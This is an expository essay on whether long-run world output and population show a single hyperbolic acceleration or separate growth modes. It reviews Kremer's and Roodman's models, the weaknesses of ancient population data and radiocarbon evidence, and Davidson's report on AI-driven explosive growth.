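# Does long-run economic history show hyperbolic growth or separate growth modes?

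## The two models and what would tell them apart

Gross world product (GWP) is the total value of goods and services the world produces in a year, adjusted for inflation. David Roodman's *Modeling the Human Trajectory* (2020) puts it at about $74 trillion in 2019, in 1990 dollars, twice the figure for 2000. The earliest doublings must have taken thousands of years. Researchers agree that growth is far faster now than in antiquity, but they disagree about the path in between. One view is that a single process has operated throughout, with the growth rate rising as the economy gets larger. The other divides history into a few eras, usually hunting, farming and industry, each with its own fairly steady growth rate, separated by comparatively brief transitions.

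The choice of model affects forecasts. If growth has been accelerating for ten thousand years, extending the trend gives unprecedented growth rates within decades. If history consists of separate eras, another jump may or may not come, and past growth rates alone are not enough to predict when.

This is why the question matters to Tom Davidson (2021), in *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, a report for the grant-making organisation then named Open Philanthropy. Davidson asks how likely "explosive growth", meaning GWP growth above 30% a year, is by 2100. He puts the probability above 10% in the main text and at about 30% in an appendix. He gives three arguments, and only the first depends on growth having accelerated over the long run. It holds that, until about 1880, more ideas led to more output, more output to more people, and more people to more ideas. This feedback loop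 ended when families began to have fewer children as they grew richer, but AI systems able to replace workers could restore it. The second argument takes models of the modern period of steady growth and lets machines substitute for labour. The third is that growth has risen before for reasons economists do not fully understand, so it would be rash to rule out another rise.

Davidson is more guarded about the historical record than his main argument suggests. In the data he uses, GWP growth first passed 0.03% a year around 5000 BCE, 0.3% around 1400 and 3% shortly after 1900. But he thinks the early figures are so uncertain that true growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. That would weaken the evidence for continuous acceleration and allow for a single slow increase in the growth rate between 1500 and 1900, a view he credits to the researcher Ben Garfinkel. Davidson lists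 "Is there evidence of super-exponential growth before the industrial revolution?" as a question for further research. His own check suggested that there is, but Garfinkel reached a different conclusion in a longer analysis, and Davidson leaves the disagreement open.

### The growth equation

Let y be the level of output, or of population, and let g be its growth rate, the yearly increase as a fraction of the level. One equation covers both steady and accelerating growth:

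g = s·y^B

Here s is a positive constant and B is the scale exponent, which sets how strongly the growth rate g depends on size. If B is 0, g always equals s, and growth is exponential with a fixed doubling time. If B is above 0, the growth rate rises with size, and growth is hyperbolic. In the strict form of hyperbolic growth B is 1, so an economy that doubles in size also doubles its growth rate. With B at 0.5, a doubling in size raises the growth rate by about 41%.

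How fast does hyperbolic growth accelerate? Take logarithms of both sides, which gives ln g = ln s + B·ln y, and differentiate with respect to time. The left side becomes (dg/dt)/g. The right side becomes B times the growth rate of y, which is g itself. So

dg/dt = B·g²

The reciprocal of the growth rate, 1/g, changes at a rate of −(dg/dt)/g², which equals −B. It therefore falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero after 1/(B·g) years, where g is the growth rate at the start. The doubling time is proportional to 1/g, so it reaches zero on the same date. At that point, the singularity, the equation gives infinite output. No author takes this as a literal forecast. Davidson argues that every growth model applies only within some range, and that this one would fail before output got near infinity.

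A growth mode is an era of exponential growth, with B at 0. The doubling time stays constant throughout the era, then drops to a new level. Robin Hanson's 2000 version adds several exponential curves together, so that each faster curve comes to dominate the total as it outgrows the last.

The table compares two invented economies. Both start at a level of 100, with an initial growth rate of 0.1% a year, compounded continuously. In the hyperbolic economy, B is 1, so the singularity is 1/0.001 = 1,000 years from the start. The other economy grows at 0.1% a year until year 800 and at 1.7% a year after that.

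| Year | Hyperbolic: level | Growth rate | Time to next doubling | Growth modes: level | Growth rate | Doubling time at that rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 100 | 0.1% | 500 years | 100 | 0.1% | 693 years |
| 500 | 200 | 0.2% | 250 years | 165 | 0.1% | 693 years |
| 750 | 400 | 0.4% | 125 years | 212 | 0.1% | 693 years |
| 875 | 800 | 0.8% | 62.5 years | 796 | 1.7% | 41 years |
| 1000 | infinite | – | – | 6,669 | 1.7% | 41 years |

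In year 875 the two economies are almost exactly the same size, and both have grown much faster recently than at the start. It is hard to tell from the first and fourth rows alone which process produced them, but the middle rows show the difference.

### The doomsday curve of 1960

The idea of hyperbolic growth entered the scientific literature through the study of population. In a short article in *Science* in November 1960, Heinz von Foerster, Patricia Mora and Lawrence Amiot, electrical engineers at the University of Illinois, argued that crowding slows the growth of fruit flies in a bottle because they compete for a fixed supply of food, but that people communicate and cooperate, so larger numbers might make them better at staying alive. Roodman (2020) points out in *On the probability distribution of long-term changes in the growth rate* that two groups that each grow at 1% a year also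 grow at 1% when counted together, so exponential growth needs no contact between them. A growth rate that depends on total size requires some interaction, such as the copying of inventions.

The three engineers fitted their curve to 24 estimates of world population from the time of Christ to 1958. The best fit had a scale exponent of about 1.01, very close to the strict form, and put the singularity late in 2026, give or take five and a half years. They gave the date as Friday, 13 November, which was von Foerster's birthday. The mathematical biologist Joel Cohen told Gibbs (2026), in *Scientists predicted doomsday for November 13, 2026*, that the choice was a joke.

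The date has now passed, with world population a little above 8 billion. Yet in 1987 Umpleby published a note in *Science* titled "World Population: Still Ahead of Schedule", and population was still ahead of the formula's projection in 1994, halfway to the date, according to Willms in *Doomsday, Friday November 13, 2026; Is it Really Coming?*. The growth rate had already peaked in 1968, at 2.1% a year, and Roodman notes that it had halved by 2020. For the start of 2020, the 1960 formula gives about 27 billion people. A curve can keep matching the level of a series for a quarter of a century after the process behind it has changed, which is a reason to look at growth rates as well as levels when judging a fit.

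Cohen faults von Foerster for not allowing for people choosing to have fewer children. The equation doesn't allow for this, but the article does discuss family size and proposes a social mechanism (a "peoplo-stat") to hold it a little above two children. Rocha (2026), in *Prediction misses the point of von Foerster's "doomsday" equation*, takes that discussion as a sign that von Foerster never believed in the doomsday date. Either way, the slowdown since 1968 shows that population growth stopped being hyperbolic, but not whether it was hyperbolic before.

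### Why a larger population might grow faster

The 1960 article presented a curve with only a loose explanation. Michael Kremer's *Population Growth and Technological Change* (1993) gives a short derivation of the same curve from economic assumptions.

Output depends on technology A, population P and a fixed amount of land. With land set to 1, output is A·P^α, where α lies between 0 and 1. Output per person is then A·P^(α−1), which falls as more people share the same land.

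The next assumption is Malthusian. Whenever income per person rises above some level m, near subsistence, population grows until income falls back to m. Setting A·P^(α−1) equal to m and solving for population gives P = (A/m)^(1/(1−α)), so population grows 1/(1−α) times as fast as technology. Kremer regards one-third as a generous figure for 1−α, the share of output that goes to land. At that value, a 1% improvement in technology eventually supports about 3% more people at the same income per person.

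The last ingredient is where ideas come from. Any number of people can use an invention once someone has made it, and Kremer assumes that each person has the same chance of inventing something however many others there are. Twice as many people then means twice as many ideas, and technology grows at the rate r·P, where r measures research productivity per person. Put the pieces together:

growth rate of population = [r/(1−α)]·P

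This is the growth equation with B equal to 1. If technology had advanced at a constant rate regardless of population, the same Malthusian assumption would have given exponential growth. The assumption is therefore compatible with both models, which differ in whether a larger population makes technology advance faster.

That link need not be exactly proportional. Researchers may duplicate each other's work, or each discovery may make the next one harder or easier. Kremer allows for this with a more general research equation from the economist Charles Jones, in which B depends on the strength of these effects. For example, if each invention adds a fixed amount to technology rather than a fixed percentage, B falls from 1 to α, or about two-thirds, and growth still accelerates, but less sharply.

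Kremer's fuller model also includes a mechanism that ends hyperbolic growth. Population takes time to respond to income, so once technology improves fast enough, births can't keep up and incomes rise. At high incomes people have fewer children, and population growth falls, as it has since the late 1960s.

### Kremer's estimates

Kremer tested the prediction on world population figures from 1,000,000 BCE to 1990, which give 37 intervals of growth. The numbers for the distant past are rough. In a simple regression of growth on population, each additional billion people goes with about 0.52 percentage points of extra annual growth (standard error 0.026), and the intercept is indistinguishable from zero, as the theory requires. Using only the data after 200 BCE barely changes the slope.

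That regression takes B to be 1. Kremer also let the data choose the exponent, with these results:

| Last interval starts in | Weighting of intervals | Estimate of B | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1980 | by length | 1.03 | 0.081 |
| 1960 | by length | 1.22 | 0.112 |
| 1980 | equal | 1.43 | 0.122 |
| 1960 | equal | 0.907 | 0.097 |

All four estimates are well above zero, which counts against a single exponential running through the whole million years. Hardly anyone defends that position, which is also inconsistent with a growth-mode model. The estimates are also less stable than their standard errors imply. With equal weights, leaving out the last two intervals lowers B from 1.43 to 0.907. Kremer says to take the estimates "with a grain of salt", because a wide range of exponents fits the data almost equally well.

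Kremer's population table also allows a cruder check. If B is exactly 1, each additional billion people should add the same amount to the annual growth rate in every period. Calculated from the start and end populations, that amount is about 2.4 percentage points between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, 0.25 from then to 1600, and 0.42 from 1600 to 1960. The small population of early farmers therefore grew much faster than a strict hyperbola predicts, and growth from the year 1 to 1600 was slower than it predicts.

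Kremer also offers evidence about the mechanism rather than the shape of the curve. Rising seas at the end of the last ice age cut off the Old World, the Americas, Australia, Tasmania and Flinders Island from one another. If people are the source of ideas, the larger territories, which started with more people, should have advanced further. By 1500 the five regions ranked in technology exactly as they ranked in land area, and the inhabitants of Flinders Island, the smallest, had died out. The chance of that order arising at random is 1 in 120. The result is striking, but it rests on five cases, and Davidson points out that Eurasia may simply have had better plants and animals to domesticate.

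### The years between farming and 1500

Kremer thinks the Industrial Revolution does not explain the whole pattern, and cites average population growth in three earlier periods: under 0.00073% a year from 200,000 to 10,000 BCE, 0.037% from 10,000 BCE to the year 1, and 0.073% from the year 1 to 1600. The first increase is at least fiftyfold, but it coincides with the arrival of farming, when the growth-mode account also predicts a jump. Only the second increase, a doubling, took place among societies that mostly farmed already.

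The same difficulty affects Kremer's regressions on shorter samples. When he weights intervals by length, population is a significant predictor of growth in every sample ending after 4000 BCE. Those samples all include the hunting era, when population and its growth rate were both tiny, so a single jump at the start of farming could produce the correlation. With equal weights, the relationship loses significance in samples that end as the Roman Empire declines, regains it in those ending around 1000, and loses it again in those ending around the Mongol conquests and the Black Death.

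The informative period therefore runs from the spread of farming to about 1500, before industry. In Kremer's figures, world population rose from 5 million in 5000 BCE to 425 million in 1500, a factor of 85. The underlying growth rate should also have risen 85-fold if B is 1, or about ninefold if B is 0.5. Under a single farming mode, it should have fluctuated without a lasting rise. The recorded rates are 0.034% a year in the millennium after 5000 BCE, 0.14% between 1000 and 500 BCE, 0.056% in the two centuries after the year 1, and slightly below zero in the fourteenth century. Better evidence would favour one accelerating process if it showed the growth rate rising steadily over this period, and separate modes if it showed the rate only fluctuating around a constant level.

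## How good the data are

Researchers have had to estimate world population and output between the spread of farming and 1500, because nobody measured either at the time. This period matters most for choosing between the two models, and the growth rates researchers calculate for it depend heavily on how they made those estimates.

### Building the series

World output is population multiplied by average income, and Roodman assembles the two separately. For population before 10,000 BCE, he follows Kremer in using Edward Deevey's figures from *Scientific American* in 1960: 125,000 humans and human ancestors in 1 million BCE, 1 million in 300,000 BCE and 3.34 million in 25,000 BCE. From 10,000 BCE to 1900, Roodman and Kremer both rely on the *Atlas of World Population History* (1978), by Colin McEvedy and Richard Jones.

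The income figures come from Angus Maddison, an economist who spent much of his career estimating the output of past centuries. He puts average world income, in 1990 dollars, at $467 in the year 1, $453 in 1000 and $566 in 1500. Roodman assumes a subsistence income of $400 for 10,000 BCE and earlier. Between 10,000 BCE and the year 1, he assumes that each 1% rise in population came with the same small percentage rise in income.

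For example, 4 million people with $400 each give a GWP of $1.6 billion in 10,000 BCE. By the year 1 the atlas has 170 million people, about 42 times as many, and income per person has risen 17%. Spreading that rise in proportion to population growth gives about $404 for each of the 5 million people alive in 5000 BCE, and a GWP of about $2 billion.

This rule can mislead over short periods. It makes average income fall from $551 to $541 between 1300 and 1400, when the Black Death cut the population, although historians think incomes in Europe rose afterwards. The rule matters less over the long run, because income changes much less than population. From 10,000 BCE to 1500, population in this series grows more than a hundredfold and income grows by about 40%, so disputes about GWP growth before 1500 are mostly about population.

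In 1998, the economist J. Bradford De Long built a gross world product series going back to 1 million BCE. If food supply limits population, higher income should lead to more people, so he used population growth to estimate early incomes. Between the early nineteenth century and about the Second World War, each extra percentage point of population growth went with $1,165 more income per person. De Long applied that slope to Kremer's population growth rates to calculate incomes for all of prehistory.

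Roodman dropped this method because the slope comes from a time when the world was escaping Malthusian conditions, and De Long applies it to a time when those conditions held. Its results also matched poorly with the estimates Maddison later published for the years before 1820. De Long has income rising from $404 in the year 1 to $494 in 1000 and $512 in 1500, whereas Maddison has a slight fall followed by a clear rise. Some of the averaging is also odd. De Long's population growth rate for the year 1 is the unweighted average of the rates for 200 BCE to 1, 1 to 14 and 14 to 200, so thirteen years count as much as two centuries. And because De Long calculates the incomes from population growth, they aren't independent evidence of whether growth was speeding up.

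De Long also offered a version that adjusts for new goods. William Nordhaus had argued that standard statistics miss much of the gain from better and more varied products, so De Long included an extra fourfold increase in output between 1800 and 2000. This raises average growth over those two centuries by about 0.7 percentage points a year. Roodman objects that products also improved between 800 and 1800, and he leaves the adjustment out because nobody can measure the earlier gains. Adjusting only the modern period makes the acceleration look sharper. Newberry, in *How have global population and GDP per capita changed over human history?*, also rejects the fourfold factor as arbitrary, but prefers De Long's unadjusted incomes to a series that assumes constant income before 1500.

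### What newer releases add

The Maddison Project, which continues Maddison's work at the University of Groningen, published its latest release in April 2024. According to the Groningen Growth and Development Centre's *The Maddison Project* (2024), the release includes income estimates for 13 countries that go back centuries before the Industrial Revolution. They show pockets of growth before 1820, with the world economy accelerating only after that date. But these estimates measure income per person, and under Malthusian conditions faster growth in output would increase the population instead. Flat incomes are therefore compatible with both hyperbolic growth and separate growth modes.

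Bolt and van Zanden's accompanying paper, *Maddison-style estimates of the evolution of the world economy* (2024), is largely about the price benchmarks that make incomes comparable between countries. The release does not include a new world total for early centuries. Its regional estimates start in 1820, as Our World in Data's *Gross domestic product (GDP)* (2024) notes. Our World in Data's *Global GDP In The Last Millennia (2022)* extends the 1820 world total back to earlier years using growth rates from another series.

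The most widely used alternative to the atlas for population is HYDE, the History Database of the Global Environment, which Dutch researchers built to study land use and climate. *HYDE data for the Global Carbon Budget (2025)* (Klein Goldewijk, 2025) lists major updates for version 3.5, including radiocarbon evidence on when farming began in Eurasia and better satellite maps of land cover, but no new estimate of how many people lived in antiquity. DataHub's *HYDE*, a repackaging of version 3.3, has about 232 million people in the year 1, the same as version 3.2 in 2017.

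### One atlas behind many series

Ben Garfinkel's *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020) traces Kremer's population figures for 10,000 to 400 BCE to "a single speculative paragraph" in a book published decades earlier. Those figures cover most of the time between the start of farming and 1500. Estimates for earlier dates are no more reliable. Newberry notes that McEvedy and Jones based their population estimate for before 10,000 BCE partly on the population density of modern gorillas.

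McEvedy and Jones's atlas gives population figures country by country after 400 BCE. The economic historian Timothy Guinnane examined how they arrived at these figures, and in *We Do Not Know the Population of Every Country in the World* (2021) he concludes that for most countries the figures before 1500 are little more than guesses. McEvedy and Jones were open about this. They wrote that there are almost no data for Germany until the late Middle Ages, and nothing to base a calculation on for north-west Africa before the nineteenth century, but they gave totals for both.

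Where there was no evidence, the population estimates often rely on a growth rate borrowed from a similar country or on a round number. Afghanistan's population is listed as exactly half of Iran's in every year before 1900. Kenya and Uganda have identical populations until 1800, and 35% of all countries have the same growth between the years 1 and 1000. Adding up many countries usually cancels some of the error, because some guesses are too high and others too low, but it cancels much less when the figures for several countries come from the same guess.

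In other places, McEvedy and Jones started from the kind of economy they thought a country had and estimated how many people it could support. Guinnane points out that using the result to study economic growth is circular. They also defended their figure for the year 1 by saying that it fitted the "exponentially rising curve" that everyone agreed on. If they chose the number to make growth look steady, steady growth in their series is not evidence against acceleration. A rise in the growth rate wouldn't be good evidence for acceleration either, because they had so little data to work from.

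Guinnane's criticism applies to every regression that uses the atlas. McEvedy and Jones rounded larger populations more coarsely, to the nearest 100,000 below a million and the nearest 25 million above a billion, so the error depends on the true size. Random error in an explanatory variable normally pulls the estimated effect towards zero, but that rule doesn't apply to this kind of error, so we can't infer that the true link between population and growth is stronger than Kremer found. Rounding alone can also make growth rates very uncertain. The atlas has Portugal growing by 39% in the fifteenth century, but the unrounded figures could imply anything from 19% to 58%.

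Guinnane also reran a well-known study of whether the potato raised population in the Old World. The result lost statistical significance without the African countries whose figures came from splitting up regional totals. Kremer and Roodman use world totals, so the splitting does not affect their work, but the guesses used to build those totals do.

Roodman reports that the other population series rarely differ by more than 30% for the same date, but this offers little reassurance because the estimates are not independent. Kremer copied McEvedy and Jones's atlas, and Maddison used it extensively for the years before 1500. *Anthropogenic land use estimates for the Holocene* (Klein Goldewijk, Beusen and colleagues, 2017) takes HYDE's figures before 1950 largely from the atlas, Maddison and the demographer Massimo Livi-Bacci, who relied on earlier figures by Jean-Noël Biraben. McEvedy and Jones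 adjusted their own world totals to stay near earlier ones, so they described the agreement as largely a matter of construction. Averaging six independent estimates, each typically wrong by 50%, would reduce the error to about 20%, but averaging six copies of one estimate would leave it at 50%.

Some differences remain despite the copying. Newberry calls HYDE essentially identical to the atlas, but some of HYDE's early figures differ widely from those Kremer took from the atlas. The growth rates below are calculated from HYDE's and Kremer's totals.

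| Period | Atlas, as used by Kremer: population (millions) | Growth per year | HYDE 3.2: population (millions) | Growth per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000–5000 BCE | 4 to 5 | 0.004% | 4.4 to 19 | 0.029% |
| 5000 BCE–1 CE | 5 to 170 | 0.071% | 19 to 232 | 0.050% |
| 1–1500 CE | 170 to 425 | 0.061% | 232 to 503 | 0.052% |

The two series differ almost fourfold for 5000 BCE. In both, growth speeds up after 5000 BCE but then increases little or not at all before 1500. Kremer's comparison showed faster growth after the year 1, but it averaged the previous ten thousand years into one slow period.

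### How much depends on the year 1

Klein Goldewijk and colleagues put error ranges around their central figures of 1% either way in 2000, 5% in 1900, 10% in 1800, 25% in 1700, 50% in 850, 75% in the year 1 and 95% in 10,000 BCE. They also give a second set, twice as wide. They based the ranges partly on the spread of published estimates and partly on their own judgement, and think it very unlikely that the true values lie outside them, but give no numerical probability. Roodman uses the narrower set to weight the data, which makes the oldest observations count about a third as much as modern ones.

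Published estimates of world population in the year 1 range from about 170 million to 330 million, or from 27% below HYDE's figure to 42% above it. Which estimate is used can determine whether growth appears to speed up or slow down. If HYDE's figures for 5000 BCE and 1500 are right, a population of 170 million in the year 1 means that growth sped up from 0.044% a year before that date to 0.072% after it. A population of 330 million means that growth slowed from 0.057% to 0.028%.

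Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, made the same point with a calculation in the comments on Garfinkel's essay. Suppose the world grew fivefold between the years 1 and 1700, and had grown at the same rate for the previous 10,000 years. Those 10,000 years contain about 5.9 periods of 1,700 years, so the world would have grown by a factor of 5 to the power 5.9, or about 13,000. Dividing HYDE's estimate of 232 million people in the year 1 by 13,000 leaves only about 18,000 people on Earth in 10,000 BCE. This is far too few, so growth must have been slower in the earlier period, which supports acceleration.

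If the world's population only doubled between the years 1 and 1500, the same growth rate over the previous ten thousand years, or about 6.7 such periods, gives growth of about 100-fold. The starting population would then be 2.3 million, which is quite plausible, and the argument for acceleration disappears. The calculation is so sensitive because it raises the growth factor after the year 1 to the power of about 6.7, so a 50% error in that factor changes the answer about 15-fold.

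HYDE's central figures are closer to the second case. In them, population grows 2.2-fold between the years 1 and 1500. At the same rate, it would have grown about 170-fold over the previous 10,000 years, from 1.3 million people. HYDE's central estimate for the start of that period is 4.4 million, but its range runs from almost zero to 8.9 million, so a constant growth rate is within the margin of error.

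Christiano accepts that the figure for the year 1 is probably too uncertain to show whether growth sped up. But discarding it does not favour separate growth modes, because that also removes one of the main pieces of evidence against a continuous acceleration, the slow growth between the years 1 and 1500. Garfinkel is confident that the world grew much faster between 1500 and 1800 than between 1200 and 1500, but he thinks most population figures for those centuries are also guesses, so he puts little weight on the exact shape of the curve.

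### Genes and dated remains

Geneticists can estimate an "effective population size" from the variation in people's DNA, without starting from someone's guess about population. It is the size of an idealised breeding population that would produce the same variation, and it can be far below the number of people alive. Groups that left no descendants contribute nothing to it. Robin Hanson used one such estimate, a population of 20,000 two million years ago, in his growth-mode model. Roodman replies that it describes only the ancestors of people living now, and is little guide to how many others there were. Changes in effective size can also reflect changes in who mixed with whom. Genetic estimates therefore can't supply the head counts that a GWP series needs.

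Radiocarbon dating provides more evidence about past populations, but it shows only relative change, not the number of people. Archaeologists collect dated remains from a region, such as charcoal and bone, and assume that more people leave more remains. Dating gives each find a range of possible ages, with a probability for each. Archaeologists add up these probabilities for all the finds to produce a curve that should rise and fall with population.

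Old remains decay or wash away. If 0.02% of them vanished every year, a population that never changed would appear to grow by 0.02% a year. Archaeologists can correct for this, but they have to assume a rate of loss, and the correction lowers the long-run growth rate they find. Coverage is also uneven, because archaeologists choose where to dig and which finds to pay to date. People can also change how much they leave behind. *The Neolithic Demographic Transition in Europe* (2014) puts the number of people per site at two to eight times higher for farmers than for foragers, so a count of dates that ignores this could miss much of the growth that farming brought.

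The curves also miss short-term changes. Tallavaara and Jørgensen (2021), in *Why are population growth rate estimates of past and present hunter–gatherers*, simulated forager populations that boomed and crashed in cycles of 50 to 100 years. They drew 5,000 dates from the simulated history, added realistic dating errors and built a radiocarbon curve. The curve showed roughly the long-term average, without the booms and crashes. Real forager populations do fluctuate like this. Tax records of the Sámi in northern Norway and Finland from the sixteenth to the eighteenth century show growth of 1% to 3% a year interrupted by sharp falls. Losing the short cycles is not a serious problem for the dispute over long-run growth, since both models are about the average. Errors in the correction for lost remains matter more because they affect the average itself.

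Zahid, Robinson and Kelly (2016), in *Agriculture, Population Growth, and Statistical Analysis of the Radiocarbon Record*, compared foragers in what is now Wyoming and Colorado with societies taking up farming in Europe. Both grew by about 0.04% a year. At that rate a population grows about 55-fold in 10,000 years, close to the 53-fold growth in HYDE between 10,000 BCE and the year 1. The radiocarbon estimate does not rely on the atlas, so it is a useful check on the overall scale of growth. The similar rates fit poorly with Hanson's growth modes, since farming should have brought a jump in the growth rate. They also fit poorly with a simple hyperbola if the farmers belonged to a larger population that shared its inventions.

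Other regional studies do find a jump. *Multiproxy bioarchaeological data reveals interplay between growth, diet and population dynamics* (2023) reports that population in the central Mediterranean rose markedly when farming arrived about 8,100 years ago and peaked some 600 years later. In Kyushu, Japan, *A Bayesian approach for fitting and comparing demographic growth models* (2021) dates a shift in the growth rate to about a century after the first evidence of rice farming. The 2014 European study found growth followed by collapses across the continent, and supported the radiocarbon evidence with a separate measure, the share of young people in cemeteries. These results are compatible with those of Zahid and colleagues if farming brought a burst of growth that later losses partly reversed.

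More recent work has improved the models but has not produced a population series for the whole world. *Demographic interactions between the last hunter-gatherers and the first farmers* (2025) fits a model of competing forager and farmer populations to radiocarbon dates from Denmark, Japan and Iberia, and reproduces most of the ups and downs in each. But each result covers only one region during the transition to farming. Newberry judges the archaeological record too patchy to support estimates of world population over many millennia.

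Alex Lintz, who worked with Garfinkel, used radiocarbon data in a master's thesis to test Kremer's claim that larger populations grow faster. The relationship did not seem to hold. Lintz found a few jumps, long periods of stagnation and no clear overall pattern until the last few hundred years. China's population, for instance, appears to have stagnated for thousands of years after farming began. Lintz has said that much of the thesis was rushed and that some details still need correcting, but recalled that the main results held.

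Christiano doubts that radiocarbon counts can track growth while people are changing how they live and what they make. He also questions whether jumps and stagnation are evidence for separate growth modes. The jumps come at different times in different regions, and he found that simulations of continuous but noisy growth produce similar curves. Garfinkel still considers radiocarbon better than the other early data, but thinks there is about a one-in-three chance that it is almost useless for telling the two models apart.

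## Fitting a single accelerating trend

Roodman's 2020 paper fits one accelerating process to gross world product from 10,000 BCE to 2019. It also measures how far history departs from that process, so it provides evidence both for and against the single-trend view.

### A growth curve with random shocks

The model has one variable, output y, and three things change it. People reinvest part of what they produce in the sources of later output, which adds s·y^(1+B) a year. Some of what they have built up wears out or is forgotten, which adds δ·y, with δ normally negative. Random shocks push output up or down. Over a very short time dt, the change in output is

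dy = (s·y^(1+B) + δ·y)·dt + σ·√(y·y^(1+B))·dW

Here dW is a random draw with an average of zero, and σ sets the size of the shocks. Dividing the first part by y gives an expected growth rate of s·y^B + δ, which is the growth equation with a small constant added.

Each shock changes later growth. A plague that shrinks the economy lowers its later growth rate, and an early invention raises it, so two histories that start at the same level can take off thousands of years apart.

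Roodman chose the square-root form of the shocks for convenience. In hyperbolic growth without shocks or depreciation, the quantity x = y^(−B) falls by the same amount every year and reaches zero at the singularity. With shocks, x fluctuates as it falls, following a process already familiar in finance, and a known formula gives its probability distribution at any later date. Roodman can therefore calculate how likely each observation is, given the one before, and the estimates are the values of s, B, δ and σ that make the whole series most likely. The drawback is that B now controls the size of the shocks as well as the growth rate, and Roodman warns that the fit may misjudge how random history has been.

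Kremer's simpler method used regressions that treated the growth not explained by population size as a separate random error for each interval. But a shock in the first half of a decade changes the size of the economy, which affects its growth in the second half. Errors therefore compound, making very high outcomes more likely than Kremer's method allows. This matters a great deal when the gaps between observations range from nine years to five thousand.

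Roodman compared his method with Kremer's on simulated histories in which the true B was 0.552. His estimates had almost no bias and a standard deviation of 0.05, compared with 0.136 for Kremer's. The comparison was bound to favour his method, since his own model generated the histories. It shows how much precision the method gains if the model is right.

### The estimates

The preferred fit uses 35 observations and estimates B at 0.55, with a standard error of 0.05, which means that each doubling of output raises the growth rate by about 47%. Projecting from output in 2019, Roodman gets a median singularity date of 2047, with a 95% range of 16 years either way. Under this model, the probability that no singularity ever comes is about 1 in 10^69. He had hoped that adding randomness would make infinite output possible rather than inevitable, but it made almost no difference.

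The results depend on which observations go in:

| Data start in | Observations after 1950 | B | Standard error | Median singularity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000,000 BCE | every year | 0.52 | 0.03 | 2060 |
| 1,000,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.63 | 0.04 | 2041 |
| 10,000 BCE | every year | 0.43 | 0.04 | 2073 |
| 10,000 BCE | every ten years | 0.55 | 0.05 | 2047 |

Roodman prefers the last row for two reasons. First, annual data include booms and slumps that soon reverse, which can lower B. Second, starting in 10,000 BCE avoids applying one set of parameters to both human ancestors without language and their descendants who had it. The million-year fit with annual data also implies that an economy at its starting level has a 98% chance of never taking off. Either humanity was very lucky or the model leaves out something important, and Roodman says it surely does.

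For world population, the same method gives a B of 0.56, about half Kremer's main estimate, and a median singularity date of 2175. It works badly for income per person, where the estimate of B is 1.7 and the typical simulated history explodes before 6000 BCE.

Roodman tests the alternative that B plays no part and growth is exponential, and all four fits to GWP reject it. But that alternative has a single underlying growth rate for the whole period, so rejecting it is not evidence against separate growth modes, and the same limitation applies to Kremer's estimates.

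### Changing the early figures

To test whether the result depends on errors in the ancient data, Roodman scaled the observations down in proportion to their uncertainty, which cuts output in 10,000 BCE to 37% of its original value and leaves recent figures almost unchanged. B fell to 0.49 and the median singularity date moved to 2050. Scaling the figures up instead gave a B of 0.62 and a median date of 2043. Using De Long's income estimates makes somewhat more difference. With both series cut off in 2000, switching to De Long's lowers B from 0.60 to 0.52 and moves the median date from 2031 to 2022.

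These checks move all the early figures in the same direction, so they are reassuring about a general bias in those figures. They do not address an error at one date relative to its neighbours, such as a wrong figure for the year 1.

Dropping the oldest data has a larger effect. Davidson reports that the method implies new ideas have become much harder to find when the series starts in the year 1000. Converting his figure with Roodman's formula gives a B of about 0.27, half the preferred value. Growth still accelerates, but each doubling of output raises the growth rate by only about a fifth.

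### Where the fit fails

Most of the recorded series lies between the 40th and 60th percentiles of histories simulated from 10,000 BCE. The simulated histories vary enormously, so even a series within this range may not fit closely. A stricter check is to find each observation's percentile in the distribution predicted from the previous observation. If the model is right, these percentiles should be spread evenly between 0 and 100, with no pattern from one to the next. In the preferred fit, they pass the test for even spread, perhaps only because there are so few of them, but fail the test for independence (p = 0.007) because the errors come in streaks.

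The table shows the streaks. The middle column gives the growth rate that the preferred estimates imply from output at the start of each interval, and the last column gives average growth in Roodman's series.

| Interval | Growth implied by output at the start | Recorded growth |
|---|---|---|
| 1–1000 | 0.16% | 0.04% |
| 1000–1500 | 0.20% | 0.17% |
| 1500–1700 | 0.32% | 0.19% |
| 1700–1820 | 0.40% | 0.52% |
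| 1820–1870 | 0.56% | 0.84% |
| 1870–1913 | 0.71% | 2.1% |
| 1913–1950 | 1.2% | 1.8% |
| 1950–1970 | 1.7% | 4.7% |
| 1970–1980 | 2.8% | 3.8% |
| 1980–1990 | 3.5% | 3.0% |
| 1990–2010 | 4.1% | 3.4% |
| 2010–2019 | 6.0% | 3.5% |

Until 1700, growth was slower than the fitted curve implies. It was faster from then until about 1980 and has been slower again since. The early shortfall is larger than it looks, because under the curve growth should also have risen within each long interval.

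These estimates draw on the whole series, including the industrial period. To see which developments broke with the past, Roodman also fitted the model only to the data before each observation. Output in 1820 was at the 95th percentile of what the earlier record implied. Output in 1870 and 1913 was above the 90th, even though the fit by then included the first decades of fast growth. Roodman takes these three high values in a row as a strong sign that nineteenth-century growth departed from the earlier pattern. The test shows that the Industrial Revolution was too large to be an ordinary fluctuation around the trend, although it looks like a small deviation from a straight line on a suitably stretched graph. The observations since 1960 are low by the same test.

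### What the infinities mean

Roodman objects to taking the infinities literally, partly because the mathematics treats innovation as a stream of infinitely small steps that spread instantly, whereas real inventions take time to adopt. This objection rules out infinite output, but output could still become enormous.

A second objection is that the model ignores natural resources. Roodman simulated an economy with technology, capital, labour, skills and a stock of resources that renews itself slowly and shrinks as people produce more. Output accelerates much as before, but as it takes off, resources collapse and output falls to almost nothing. The simulation shows that a model can reproduce accelerating growth without output becoming infinite. It isn't a forecast, partly because the people in it never change their behaviour when resources run short.

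Roodman concludes that the singularity is a sign of instability. When every input to production depends on output, steady growth is very hard to maintain, and the economy tends either to speed up or to decline. Standard growth models avoid this by assuming that technology and population grow at fixed rates for reasons outside the model. Roodman therefore takes the fit as evidence for a wide range of possible futures, including collapse, and not for a singularity in 2047 in particular.

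### Starting from the actual growth rate

One of Davidson's two main objections to using the model as a forecast is that its starting point is wrong. Output in 2019 was $73,640 billion. Raising that to the power 0.552 gives about 486, and multiplying by the estimate of s, 0.000147, gives growth of 7.1% a year, which matches the figure Davidson reports for 2019. Actual growth was 2.9%, according to the International Monetary Fund growth rates and United Nations population figures that Roodman uses for the last years of his series.

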